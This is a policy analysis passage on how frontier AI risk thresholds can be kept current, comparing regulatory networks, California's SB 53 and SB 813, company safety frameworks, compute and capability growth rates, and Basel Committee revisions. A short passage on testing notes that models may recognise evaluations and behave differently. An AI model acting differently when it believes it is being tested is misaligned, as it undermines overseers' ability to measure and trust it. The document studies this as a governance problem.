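Eckert and Börzel (2012), in *Experimentalist governance*, introduced a symposium of critics of Sabel and Zeitlin's theory. Börzel (2012) asked in the subtitle of *Experimentalist governance in the EU* whether the idea was "the emperor's new clothes". Börzel also asked how it differed from existing concepts of governance, how common it was compared with the alternatives, how it affected policy, and whether it eased or worsened the EU's democratic deficit. The question about effects is the most damaging, because Sabel and Zeitlin had conceded in 2007 that the evidence did not allow a full assessment of effectiveness and that they had described the institutions largely as their designers intended them to work.

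Others questioned the theory's reach. Fossum called it a useful device for describing policymaking in complex and diverse political systems, and examined its assumptions and its relation to hierarchy. Verdun (2012), in *Experimentalist governance in the European Union*, saw its insight as applying to cases where EU institutions lack clear authority and member states will not accept a single policy. *New Governance fatigue?* criticises the wider family of ideas about flexible, networked government in the EU for suppressing political contestation and having dubious democratic credentials.

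Sabel and Zeitlin replied in *Experimentalism in the EU* (2012) that experimentalist methods spread as the problem facing officials shifts from ignorance to uncertainty, and that this changes what accountability and democracy must look like. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks officials usually know what they are doing.

Burkard Eberlein raised the most specific doubt about whether such regimes last, which is that experimentalism reduces the uncertainty it depends on. Eberlein had studied the Florence Forum closely and concluded that experiments mattered most at the beginning. Once officials understood the technical problems, they could also see who would win and lose from each solution. Conflict returned, and legislation and competition law took over much of the work.

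Rangoni and Zeitlin tested this claim by following electricity regulation up to 2019. They considered several possible outcomes, including a lasting return to ordinary hierarchical rule-making, a temporary return that ended when new problems led to more experiments, and a sequence in which each solution raised a narrower question. The auction case fits the last outcome. They also found that from 2015 officials had set up standing committees to monitor all the electricity rules and propose changes, which suggests that officials expected more unforeseen problems.

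Their evidence is better on auctions than on the rest. In 2013 the energy regulators' agency recommended a new framework for compensating network operators that carry other countries' electricity, and the Commission had still not acted when Rangoni and Zeitlin finished their study. They explain that the old scheme worked tolerably, that only about €200 million a year was at stake, and that officials had more urgent problems, some of which they tackled through other rules. Nobody had yet amended any of the detailed network codes either. Rangoni and Zeitlin treat the provisions for review as a sign that officials felt uncertain, but EU laws routinely contain review clauses, which take little effort to write. Zeitlin also helped invent the theory and co-wrote much of the research that supports it.

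These regimes seem to mix the two styles. Mathieu and Rangoni, in *Balancing experimentalist and hierarchical governance in European Union electricity and telecommunications regulation* (2019), described the balance as "a matter of degrees". Zeitlin and Rangoni found that EU electricity rules have become more uniform and much more detailed, leaving countries less discretion, while officials and companies continue to revise them together in light of experience. A sceptic could call that ordinary regulation with unusually good consultation. This more uniform version may be more useful for AI, since developers and most of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed would prefer one threshold everywhere to a different one in each country.

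### How far frontier AI fits

Frontier AI meets the condition of uncertainty, at least for some thresholds. Officials do not know which measure best predicts danger, and even OpenAI could not tell at first whether Astra had crossed the company's own threshold. But De Búrca and colleagues say that experimentalist methods are for people who broadly know what outcomes they want and are unsure how to get them. That describes compute and capability thresholds fairly well but risk thresholds badly, because countries that disagree about how much danger is tolerable will not settle that disagreement by comparing test results.

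Power is less evenly spread than the theory requires. No government can set a threshold for the whole world, but the few with frontier developers can regulate them without asking anyone else. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's compute threshold and can also amend it, so the arrangement looks more like competition policy than electricity regulation. National regulators would have little reason to run serious experiments if they expected Brussels or Washington to decide anyway.

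Countries may be too interdependent to experiment much with the threshold itself, because people abroad can use a model released under a lax threshold to attack countries with strict ones. Regulators could still try different tests, reporting duties and audits while keeping a common threshold that they revise together, much as electricity regulators now do.

An international AI network also has no obvious penalty default. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, and the equivalent would be to limit market access for models from countries that do not take part. Another option is a rule that sharply tightens the threshold on a fixed date unless regulators agree on a new one first. Either could work only if governments believed the others would enforce it, even at some cost to their own companies.

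Finally, the members need failures they can learn from without serious harm. A botched link between the German and Danish electricity markets was embarrassing but fairly easy to undo. In maritime safety, the EU created its agency only after disasters that included the sinking of the ferry *Estonia*. Rangoni and Zeitlin point out that researchers have also found experimentalist regulation in nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling, where a serious accident is intolerable and regulators learn a good deal from near misses. AI has near misses too, such as alarming test results and incidents contained in time. Developers see most of them first, so regulators could compare their thresholds properly only if companies had to report these events to all the regulators.

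## The case against informal networks, and the alternatives

Slaughter's networks and Sabel and Zeitlin's peer reviews both work best when officials treat a threshold as a shared technical problem. Sceptics doubt that officials will still do so once a rule costs their own country's companies money. Other critics object that citizens never agreed to let officials settle such matters with foreign colleagues. If either objection is right, thresholds must be kept up to date some other way, and some American states have started trying alternatives.

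### Why regulators fall out

Pierre-Hugues Verdier (2009), then a law professor at Boston University, made the argument about national interests in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*. He asked whether networks can solve the problems they take on, and left the debate over legitimacy to others.

He argues that networks work well when members only need to coordinate, because everyone then gains from a common rule and nobody gains from breaking it. For example, two antitrust agencies reviewing the same merger both benefit from matching their procedures. Networks do badly when the choice of rule creates winners and losers, or when each member would be better off quietly ignoring a rule that everyone else followed.

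Verdier argues that regulators answer to politicians and courts at home, so they cannot sacrifice a domestic industry for the good of the world. When a proposed rule would hurt one country's companies more than another's, regulators split along national lines. They cannot trade concessions as treaty negotiators can, so they can agree only by weakening the standard or adopting the one that the most powerful members want. Companies then press their own regulators to apply it leniently. The network has little ability to detect or punish lenient enforcement, so Verdier expects the standard to unravel over time.

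Verdier argues that accountability to their own governments stops officials in networks from agreeing on good rules and keeping to them. This is a problem for Slaughter, who reassures critics that these officials still answer to their governments.

Verdier's examples fit the pattern. Regulators in developed markets cooperated well against securities fraud but struggled with offshore financial centres, which attract business partly with laxer rules. Powerful countries eventually pressured those centres through other bodies, including the Financial Action Task Force. Bank capital rules worked at first, but banks gradually persuaded their national regulators to loosen them.

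*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, defends networks against Verdier's criticism. It argues that Verdier held them to a standard of perfect compliance that treaties do not meet either, and that large treaty organisations often sign up many countries and then do very little. It also argues that coordination is valuable, since people enter most contracts because both sides expect to gain. But it gives networks only "two cheers" and concedes that they "do not work when we would most like them to work". In the financial crisis that began in 2008, the Basel Committee was nearly silent at first and the G20 governments organised the response. If regulators discovered that an AI threshold had let through a very dangerous model, that would be a similar emergency, and heads of government would probably take over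 again.

### Which kind of problem an AI threshold is

Bommasani and colleagues listed eight examples of frontier models in March 2025. Five came from American companies and three from Chinese ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent). An effective threshold would therefore mostly constrain companies in two countries that are competing for the lead.

Some of the work is still a matter of coordination, because regulators everywhere would benefit from counting training compute the same way, describing test results in the same format and agreeing on what counts as a serious incident. These standards would not slow the development of anyone's best model, so even rivals could probably agree on them and update them fairly often.

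Setting the threshold itself is different because it creates winners and losers. Choosing compute as the metric, for example, favours developers that get strong capabilities from relatively little of it. Governments have also already chosen different numbers. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, so a common threshold would require California to regulate more developers or the EU to regulate fewer.

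The temptation to defect also looks stronger than in banking. If one government delays applying a new threshold by two months, its company may gain a two-month lead over its main competitor. Other members would struggle to detect the delay because developers hold most of the evidence. Each government might reasonably suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

Verdier describes two ways to reach agreement. One is for the powerful to impose their rule, which is unlikely to work between the United States and China because neither can easily make the other comply. They would more probably settle on a threshold too high to affect any current model. A network of the United States and its allies could do better, but it would not cover Chinese developers, and the United States would have most of the influence because it would have most of the developers.

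The strongest reply is that some dangers, such as cyberattacks, threaten both countries. Shared danger helps governments agree on a goal, but each would still prefer the other to bear the burden. Verdier's pessimism therefore seems justified for any threshold that would delay a leading model, but much less so for the definitions and test methods, which also go out of date.

### Officials whom citizens cannot see or remove

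The democratic objection, which Slaughter sets out at some length, would hold even if a network's rules were good. Antonio Perez accused government networks of "Platonic Guardianship", after the philosopher-rulers in Plato's *Republic*. The worry is that specialists who spend years together start to see political trade-offs as neutral questions of expertise. Philip Alston thought networks moved decisions from fairly open forums into "the back rooms". Sol Picciotto blamed networks' lack of legitimacy on their informality and confidentiality, the qualities that most attract officials to them.

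AI thresholds are vulnerable to this criticism because they look technical. A small change in how capable a model must be before safeguards apply is also a decision about how much risk the public should bear so that a company can release its product sooner. Citizens of countries without a testing laboratory would have the least influence, because only countries with experts can send them to the meetings.

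Secrecy also makes networks hard to study. In *The On-Going Debate Over Transnational Governmental Regulatory Networks, Global Governance, and Legitimacy* (2009), the legal scholar Kenneth Anderson recalled a conference speaker who had belonged to a banking network and thought it was great. When she later became an academic and tried to research it, nobody would talk to her or show her documents.

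Anderson separates accountability from democratic legitimacy. An unelected body whose work is checked by courts and auditors can be more accountable than an elected government with weak checks. On this view, a network gets its legitimacy from its members' governments, provided that officials stay within the powers they have at home and any member can leave. Anderson therefore accepts networks for coordination but not for governing.

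The fastest way to update thresholds would be for each legislature to order its regulator to adopt whatever number the network chose. On Anderson's view, the network would then be governing rather than coordinating. A commenter on Anderson's post suggested that a global body might instead earn legitimacy by answering to everyone whose interests it affects. Grant and Keohane's participation model of accountability requires much the same thing.

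Slaughter replies that many countries protect central bankers from politics, and asks why they should face more political control when they work with foreign colleagues. She also sees little evidence of a secret cabal, since the Basel Committee later tried to adopt similar rules and failed. But she concedes that the fear would be more justified if networks made rules that their members could enforce directly, with no other political input. A network that could quickly change binding AI thresholds would meet that description.

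The usual remedies also have drawbacks. Slaughter notes that openness can give organised interests more access to a network. Joseph Weiler, a scholar of EU law, pointed out that a right to documents is of little use to people who do not know what is going on and so cannot tell which ones to request. Inviting companies and campaigners to join, as the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues would prefer, gives more influence to the people Martin Shapiro called "experts and enthusiasts", who do not represent the public either.

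### Laws that schedule their own review

Legislators can avoid some of these problems by writing the threshold into law and ordering officials to review it regularly. California did this in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, with annual revenues above $500 million, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

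California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update these definitions. It must consider technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, so if a network of regulators agreed on a threshold, it could influence California's. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the department had not filed it by August 2026, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

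The department can only advise, and the Legislature has to change the law. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law replaced that power with the annual report.

Under this process, an outdated threshold could take two years to revise even if nobody opposed the change. A threshold that went out of date just after one report would have to wait a year for the next. If the department then recommended a new threshold on 1 January 2027, the change would probably apply from the start of 2028, since new California laws usually take effect the January after they pass. SB 53 itself took almost nine months from its introduction on 7 January 2025 to its signature on 29 September, according to the legislative record in AGORA's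 *California SB 53 September 2025*.

SB 53 can tolerate this delay because its compute threshold determines who must publish information, while companies decide which capabilities are dangerous. According to the committee's analysis of the final bill, developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but need not meet any particular standard. They can therefore revise their own capability thresholds as quickly as they like. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. However, the state can penalise a company for breaking its own rules but not for writing weak ones.

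New York made a similar choice in its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers and report annually. A permanent office should be better able than a general technology department to notice when a threshold is out of date. In July 2026 Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers, as StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

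California may take more of the decisions away from companies. In November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI developers, require independent testing throughout development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators adopted these recommendations, the state's standards would matter far more, and so would any delay in updating them.

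Writing thresholds into law does not stop industry from influencing them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. An earlier version required annual independent audits, but the final law does not. Reporters and voters could at least compare the drafts, which they usually cannot do with a network's working papers. But California legislators answer only to Californians, although their decisions about the state's developers affect people around the world. Statutes therefore do better than networks under Grant and Keohane's delegation model of accountability, but little better under their participation model.

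### Private rule-makers with a state licence

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, thinks governments are too slow to set these rules themselves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify AI developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and it would protect developers from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The private bodies could compete by using different standards and ways of checking compliance, and the government would supervise them.

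Ball also objects to thresholds based on models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed some of those models. A fixed threshold also comes to cover small companies as the frontier advances. Ball would rather regulate the companies at the frontier, including their internal procedures and all their models. This would reduce the need to update thresholds, but somebody would still have to decide which companies to regulate and when a company should hold back a model.

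Private bodies could change their standards quickly because they would not need a legislative vote or consensus among governments. Developers would join to avoid lawsuits, so the threat of being sued would work like the penalty defaults that Sabel and Zeitlin recommend. However, the threat would work only if developers expected to lose in court.

The obvious danger is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, but the government would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad certifier. The legal protection also weakens accountability, because someone harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified model could lose the ability to sue its developer. Suing is one of the few ways an outsider can directly impose a penalty.

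California has adopted part of this idea. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations under the state's Government Operations Agency. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the California State Senate. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal, sponsored the bill. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), the version legislators considered in July listed no protection from lawsuits. Without that protection, developers have much less reason to volunteer.

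The July version would have created a seven-member commission to write standards and review them at least once a year. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that such standards might bypass public comment and judicial review, and that seven people could not have enough expertise. Critics of informal networks raise almost the same procedural objection, so moving decisions to domestic experts does not resolve that objection.

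A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance opposed them because it feared fragmented standards. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June 2026 that would make large frontier developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. The bill would keep Ball's private checkers but make using them compulsory.

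Companies could also agree on a threshold among themselves, but competition law makes this risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

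The suit may fail, since public statements fall short of a deal to withhold products. But a shared rule about when to pause a model would look much more like such a deal, and company lawyers are probably aware of this. Ball raises a similar concern about companies sharing safety information, and suggests that a government or private intermediary could reduce the risk. Regulators who agree on a threshold and impose it under their own legal powers largely avoid this problem, an advantage of informal networks that critics tend to overlook.

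### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to a few questions:

- **Do regulators mostly share a problem, or are they dividing up its costs?** Slaughter expects repeated contact to build trust, while Verdier expects regulators to defend their own industries.
- **Which step causes most of the delay?** Supporters of networks blame treaties and ratification. Verdier's argument implies that agreement itself is the obstacle, and in California the slow part is amending the law.
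- **Where does industry have the most influence?** Companies can lobby legislators, supply a network's evidence or choose a lenient certifier.
- **Who must be able to overturn a threshold?** Sabel and Zeitlin put much of their trust in informed peers and Anderson in elected governments. Ball would leave a good deal to competition between certifiers that the government supervises.
- **Can officials separate the technical part of a threshold from the political part?** If they can, a network could keep test methods current while legislatures decide how much risk to accept.
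- **Should thresholds apply to models at all?** If Ball is right that they should apply to companies, much of the work of revising them changes.

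## How quickly AI thresholds go out of date

California could need two years to correct a compute threshold that nobody defends any longer. How much this delay matters depends on how far frontier models advance in that time, which also determines how quickly a network of regulators would have to act.

### Compute, efficiency and the length of tasks

According to *Trends in AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is four to six times a year. For AI models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI estimates growth of 4.4 times a year.

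Growth in training compute may slow soon. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would stop making economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer and developers did not make up for it, for example by using more chips, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

Developers also learn to get the same performance from less compute, but the size of this gain is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's dashboard lists software efficiency as a cause of progress without giving a rate. Anthropic explained a definition in its Responsible Scaling Policy with the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold. Those figures are not measurements, so any calculation that uses them is rough.

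The third rate is how quickly models become more capable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives each model a set of software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In January, METR (2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026), so the faster rates are probably a little overstated.

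Progress may have sped up again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used non-public data from the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

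### What a revision lag costs

If the frontier grows by a factor of *g* each year and regulators take *L* years to correct a threshold, the old threshold is off by a factor of *g*^*L* when the correction takes effect. If *g* is 4, a six-month lag gives a factor of 4^0.5, or 2, and a five-year lag gives 4^5, or 1,024. For task length, the factor is 2^(365*L*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time in days.

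| Revision lag | Compute, growing 4× a year | Compute, growing 5× a year | Task length, doubling every 196 days | Task length, doubling every 89 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 1 year | 4 | 5 | 3.6 | 17 |
| 2 years | 16 | 25 | 13 | 295 |
| 5 years | 1,024 | 3,125 | 635 | about 1.5 million |

The last figure extends a trend measured over about two years to five years, so it is not a forecast. The shorter lags are more informative. To keep a compute threshold from ever being off by more than a factor of two, regulators would have to finish all four steps of a revision in 5.2 months. Under Basel's normal timetable, agreeing on a new standard alone takes about four months, which would leave about five weeks to notice the problem, adopt the new number in each country and apply it to a model. If the pace of capability progress has doubled, capabilities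 now advance as far during a one-year lag as they used to during a two-year lag.

Legislators could avoid some of this by writing the growth rate into the threshold, so that it rises automatically each year. If they assumed fivefold annual growth and the true rate was sixfold, the threshold would be off by a factor of 1.44 after two years, compared with 36 for a fixed threshold. This works if the only aim is to keep up with the frontier, but a compute threshold usually has a second purpose.

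### Why one number goes wrong in two directions

Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers ordinary models as well as frontier ones. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 operations, which is 50 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and five times California's. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it goes from the EU's threshold to that level in about 2.4 years. At that rate, a developer two years behind Grok 4 in compute would use about 2×10^25 operations and still cross the EU's threshold. California limits the problem by reserving most duties for companies with large revenues.

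The same 10^25 threshold also misses capable models that developers train with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 3.3×10^24 next year and 1.1×10^24 the year after. This failure is harder to document than the first, because developers below the threshold have less reason to tell regulators what their models can do.

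Changes in training methods can also weaken the link between compute and capability. Since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. Training compute for frontier models grew at a roughly constant rate throughout. Ball's complaint that older thresholds would have missed some reasoning models is consistent with this.

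The two failures call for opposite corrections. Regulators would have to raise the threshold fivefold each year to keep singling out the frontier, but cut it to a third each year to keep catching the same dangerous capability. After two years, the two resulting thresholds would differ by a factor of 225 (25 times 9). Regulators therefore have to decide what a threshold is for before they calculate a new one, as the European Commission must whenever it considers amending the EU's threshold. The choice is partly political, since raising the threshold exempts some companies and lowering it covers more of them.

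### How companies have revised their own frameworks

How often AI companies revise their policies is a rough guide to how fast thresholds can be updated, because companies see the evidence first and don't need anyone else's agreement. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, about once every four months. Five of those revisions came between 24 February and 8 July 2026. According to Anthropic, the July version was still current on 2 December.

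OpenAI has moved more slowly. OpenAI (2023) published the first Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023 and replaced it sixteen months later, in April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added the Frontier Governance Framework but kept the 2025 document as the foundation. OpenAI had revised its main framework once in the more than two and a half years before the rewrite that began in August 2026.

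Anthropic's revisions have both tightened and loosened its policy. In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it added another for models that could help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since February 2026 it has had to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and since July it has had to disclose when it redacts anything from the public version.

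Over the same period Anthropic relaxed other requirements. The original policy required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt autonomously. An October 2024 update required only further testing and faster preparation when a model reached that level, and allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders.

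The longer testing interval may have been sensible. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and found that a three-month cycle led staff to prioritize frequent testing over better methods. Regulators who tried to revise thresholds every quarter could have the same problem, particularly if the same few experts had to both run the tests and negotiate the thresholds.

The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. But the company also separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to those recommendations unilaterally.

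Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Another is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own protections are weaker. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

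OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework also let the company take rivals' releases into account. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but would now release a "high-risk" model with suitable safeguards and consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) emphasised that the company had strengthened its requirements for reducing risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but complained that the framework did not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

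Both companies therefore revised their frameworks partly because of what competitors might do. Verdier expects regulators to feel the same pressure on behalf of their own industries. Anthropic would prefer third parties to govern all frontier developers, with countries harmonising their rules and standards of evidence. That is close to the case for a network, but a network would help only if it covered the competitors that companies worry about.

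### A threshold that Anthropic kept rewriting

Anthropic has had particular trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. It split the threshold into two levels in March 2025, rewrote it in February 2026, clarified it in April and changed it again in July. Under the current version, a company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if it has seen AI double the pace of progress, or expects it to, compared with both the pace it would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help.

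The July revision addressed the possibility that AI greatly speeds up research while overall progress stays constant because another source of progress is declining. Anthropic decided that this would not count toward the threshold, since the trend might continue without accelerating. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. The company based this claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's research as a whole and the second concerns a single model.

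It is unclear whether Anthropic noticed in time. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had crossed it by early November.

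If the July date is right, Anthropic took almost four months to recognise the crossing, even with complete access to its own data. Regulators would probably take longer. Anthropic acknowledged in a filing on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Benchmarks lag because they measure models that earlier research produced. Letting expectations count toward the threshold reduces this delay, but makes the decision depend on forecasts that outsiders mostly cannot see.

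### Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of testing

Thresholds can also fail because a model improves faster than anyone planned for. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. If the model was seven months ahead of the trend, a regulator planning around the trend would have expected this ability in about November. Even a six-month revision begun the day Anthropic announced the model would have finished only shortly before then.

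The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic presumably restricted the model on its own judgement. That worked in this case, but a regulator could hardly have used a less cautious company's own rules to compel it to do the same.

Mythos Preview also exposed a limit in METR's tests. When METR added the model to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The January set of 228 tasks included only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. If a model can do nearly all the tasks, testers can tell that it is very capable but not how capable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are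 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Even below that ceiling, whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on the analyst's choices. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes using all its tasks, but at 7 hours 11 minutes without the public ones. Both calculations are reasonable, but Opus 4.6 would have crossed a legal threshold of eight hours only on the first. METR thinks the choice of tasks creates even more uncertainty than the choice of statistical model, often a factor of two in either direction.

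Testers can also fail to draw out what a model can do. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low. A newer worry is that models may recognise a test and behave differently, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that this happens more often than the company believes.

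Testing also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, does not promise to cover every important release, and had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 when it last updated its list in May. OpenAI's rule for Astra deals with some of these problems, because the duties began when the company could not rule out a threshold crossing. But the argument then becomes how much testing is enough to rule one out.

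### Do thresholds tied to harm last longer?

Compute is two steps removed from harm. Regulators might rarely need to change a threshold defined by the harm they want to prevent. For example, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons applies when a model could let a well-resourced team, working on a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 or worse, do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold does not rise as people get used to stronger models.

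OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities supports the same argument. The company wrote the definition in April 2025 and could still apply it to Astra sixteen months later. Over that period, a fixed compute threshold would have fallen behind the frontier by a factor of about 8.5. OpenAI mainly found fault with its approach to developing such a model safely, so the duties seem to have gone out of date faster than the definition.

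Definitions based on harm still need some revision. Anthropic rewrote its biological threshold in May 2026 to follow the danger more closely. Its automated-research threshold needed far more work, partly because the company defined it by the pace of progress, which is several steps removed from any particular harm.

The tests also go out of date much faster than the definitions. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them that way. It now has to make a convincing case that a model is safely below a threshold. By February 2026 it found that ruling out that a model had reached its automated-research threshold required more subjective judgements than it would like. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's February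 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

A network could therefore revise a definition of harm every few years, which a body like the Basel Committee could manage, but it would have to update the tests every few months. Relying on these tests would also give more power to whoever interprets the results. An outsider who knows how a company trained a model can check whether the training used 10^25 operations. But to check whether the model could replace a leading weapons specialist, the outsider would need access to the model, rare expertise and test results that neither companies nor governments will want to publish.

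## How fast banking and export-control networks have revised their numbers

The Basel Committee could in principle agree on a new standard in about four months, but it has usually taken much longer, and countries have then needed years to apply the result. Its capital rules, which date from 1988, provide the longest record of an informal network revising numerical limits. The Wassenaar Arrangement's limits on exported computers are a closer match for AI, because they were set in operations per second for a machine, much as compute thresholds are set in total operations for a training run.

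### A committee that cannot give orders

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany disrupted currency markets. According to the Committee's own history, its early work mainly aimed to ensure that no international bank escaped supervision. It turned to capital in the early 1980s, when the Latin American debt crisis raised fears that the largest banks' capital had fallen too low.

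The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, but under its *Charter* a member that cannot copy a standard into its own law promises to come as close as possible. Members also promise to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests". They began reviewing one another's rules in 2012 and publish the deviations they find. Neil Esho, then the Committee's Secretary General, explained in *Just get it done* (2025) that the Committee cannot force compliance or impose penalties, though investors can take account of what the reviews reveal.

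### Seven revisions since 1988

Capital is the money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. The 1988 Accord required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full and needed $8 of capital, while a $100 mortgage counted at half its value and needed $4.

The last date in each row below is the Committee's own deadline or start date, which some members missed.

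| Revision | First proposal | Agreement | Members due to apply it | Months to agree | Months from agreement to start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 Accord | December 1987 | July 1988 | End of 1992 | 7 | 53 |
| Market-risk amendment | April 1993 | January 1996 | End of 1997 | 33 | 23 |
| Basel II | June 1999 | June 2004 | End of 2006 | 60 | 30 |
| 2009 repairs | January 2009 | July 2009 | End of 2011 | 6 | 29 |
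| Basel III | December 2009 | December 2010 | January 2013 | 12 | 25 |
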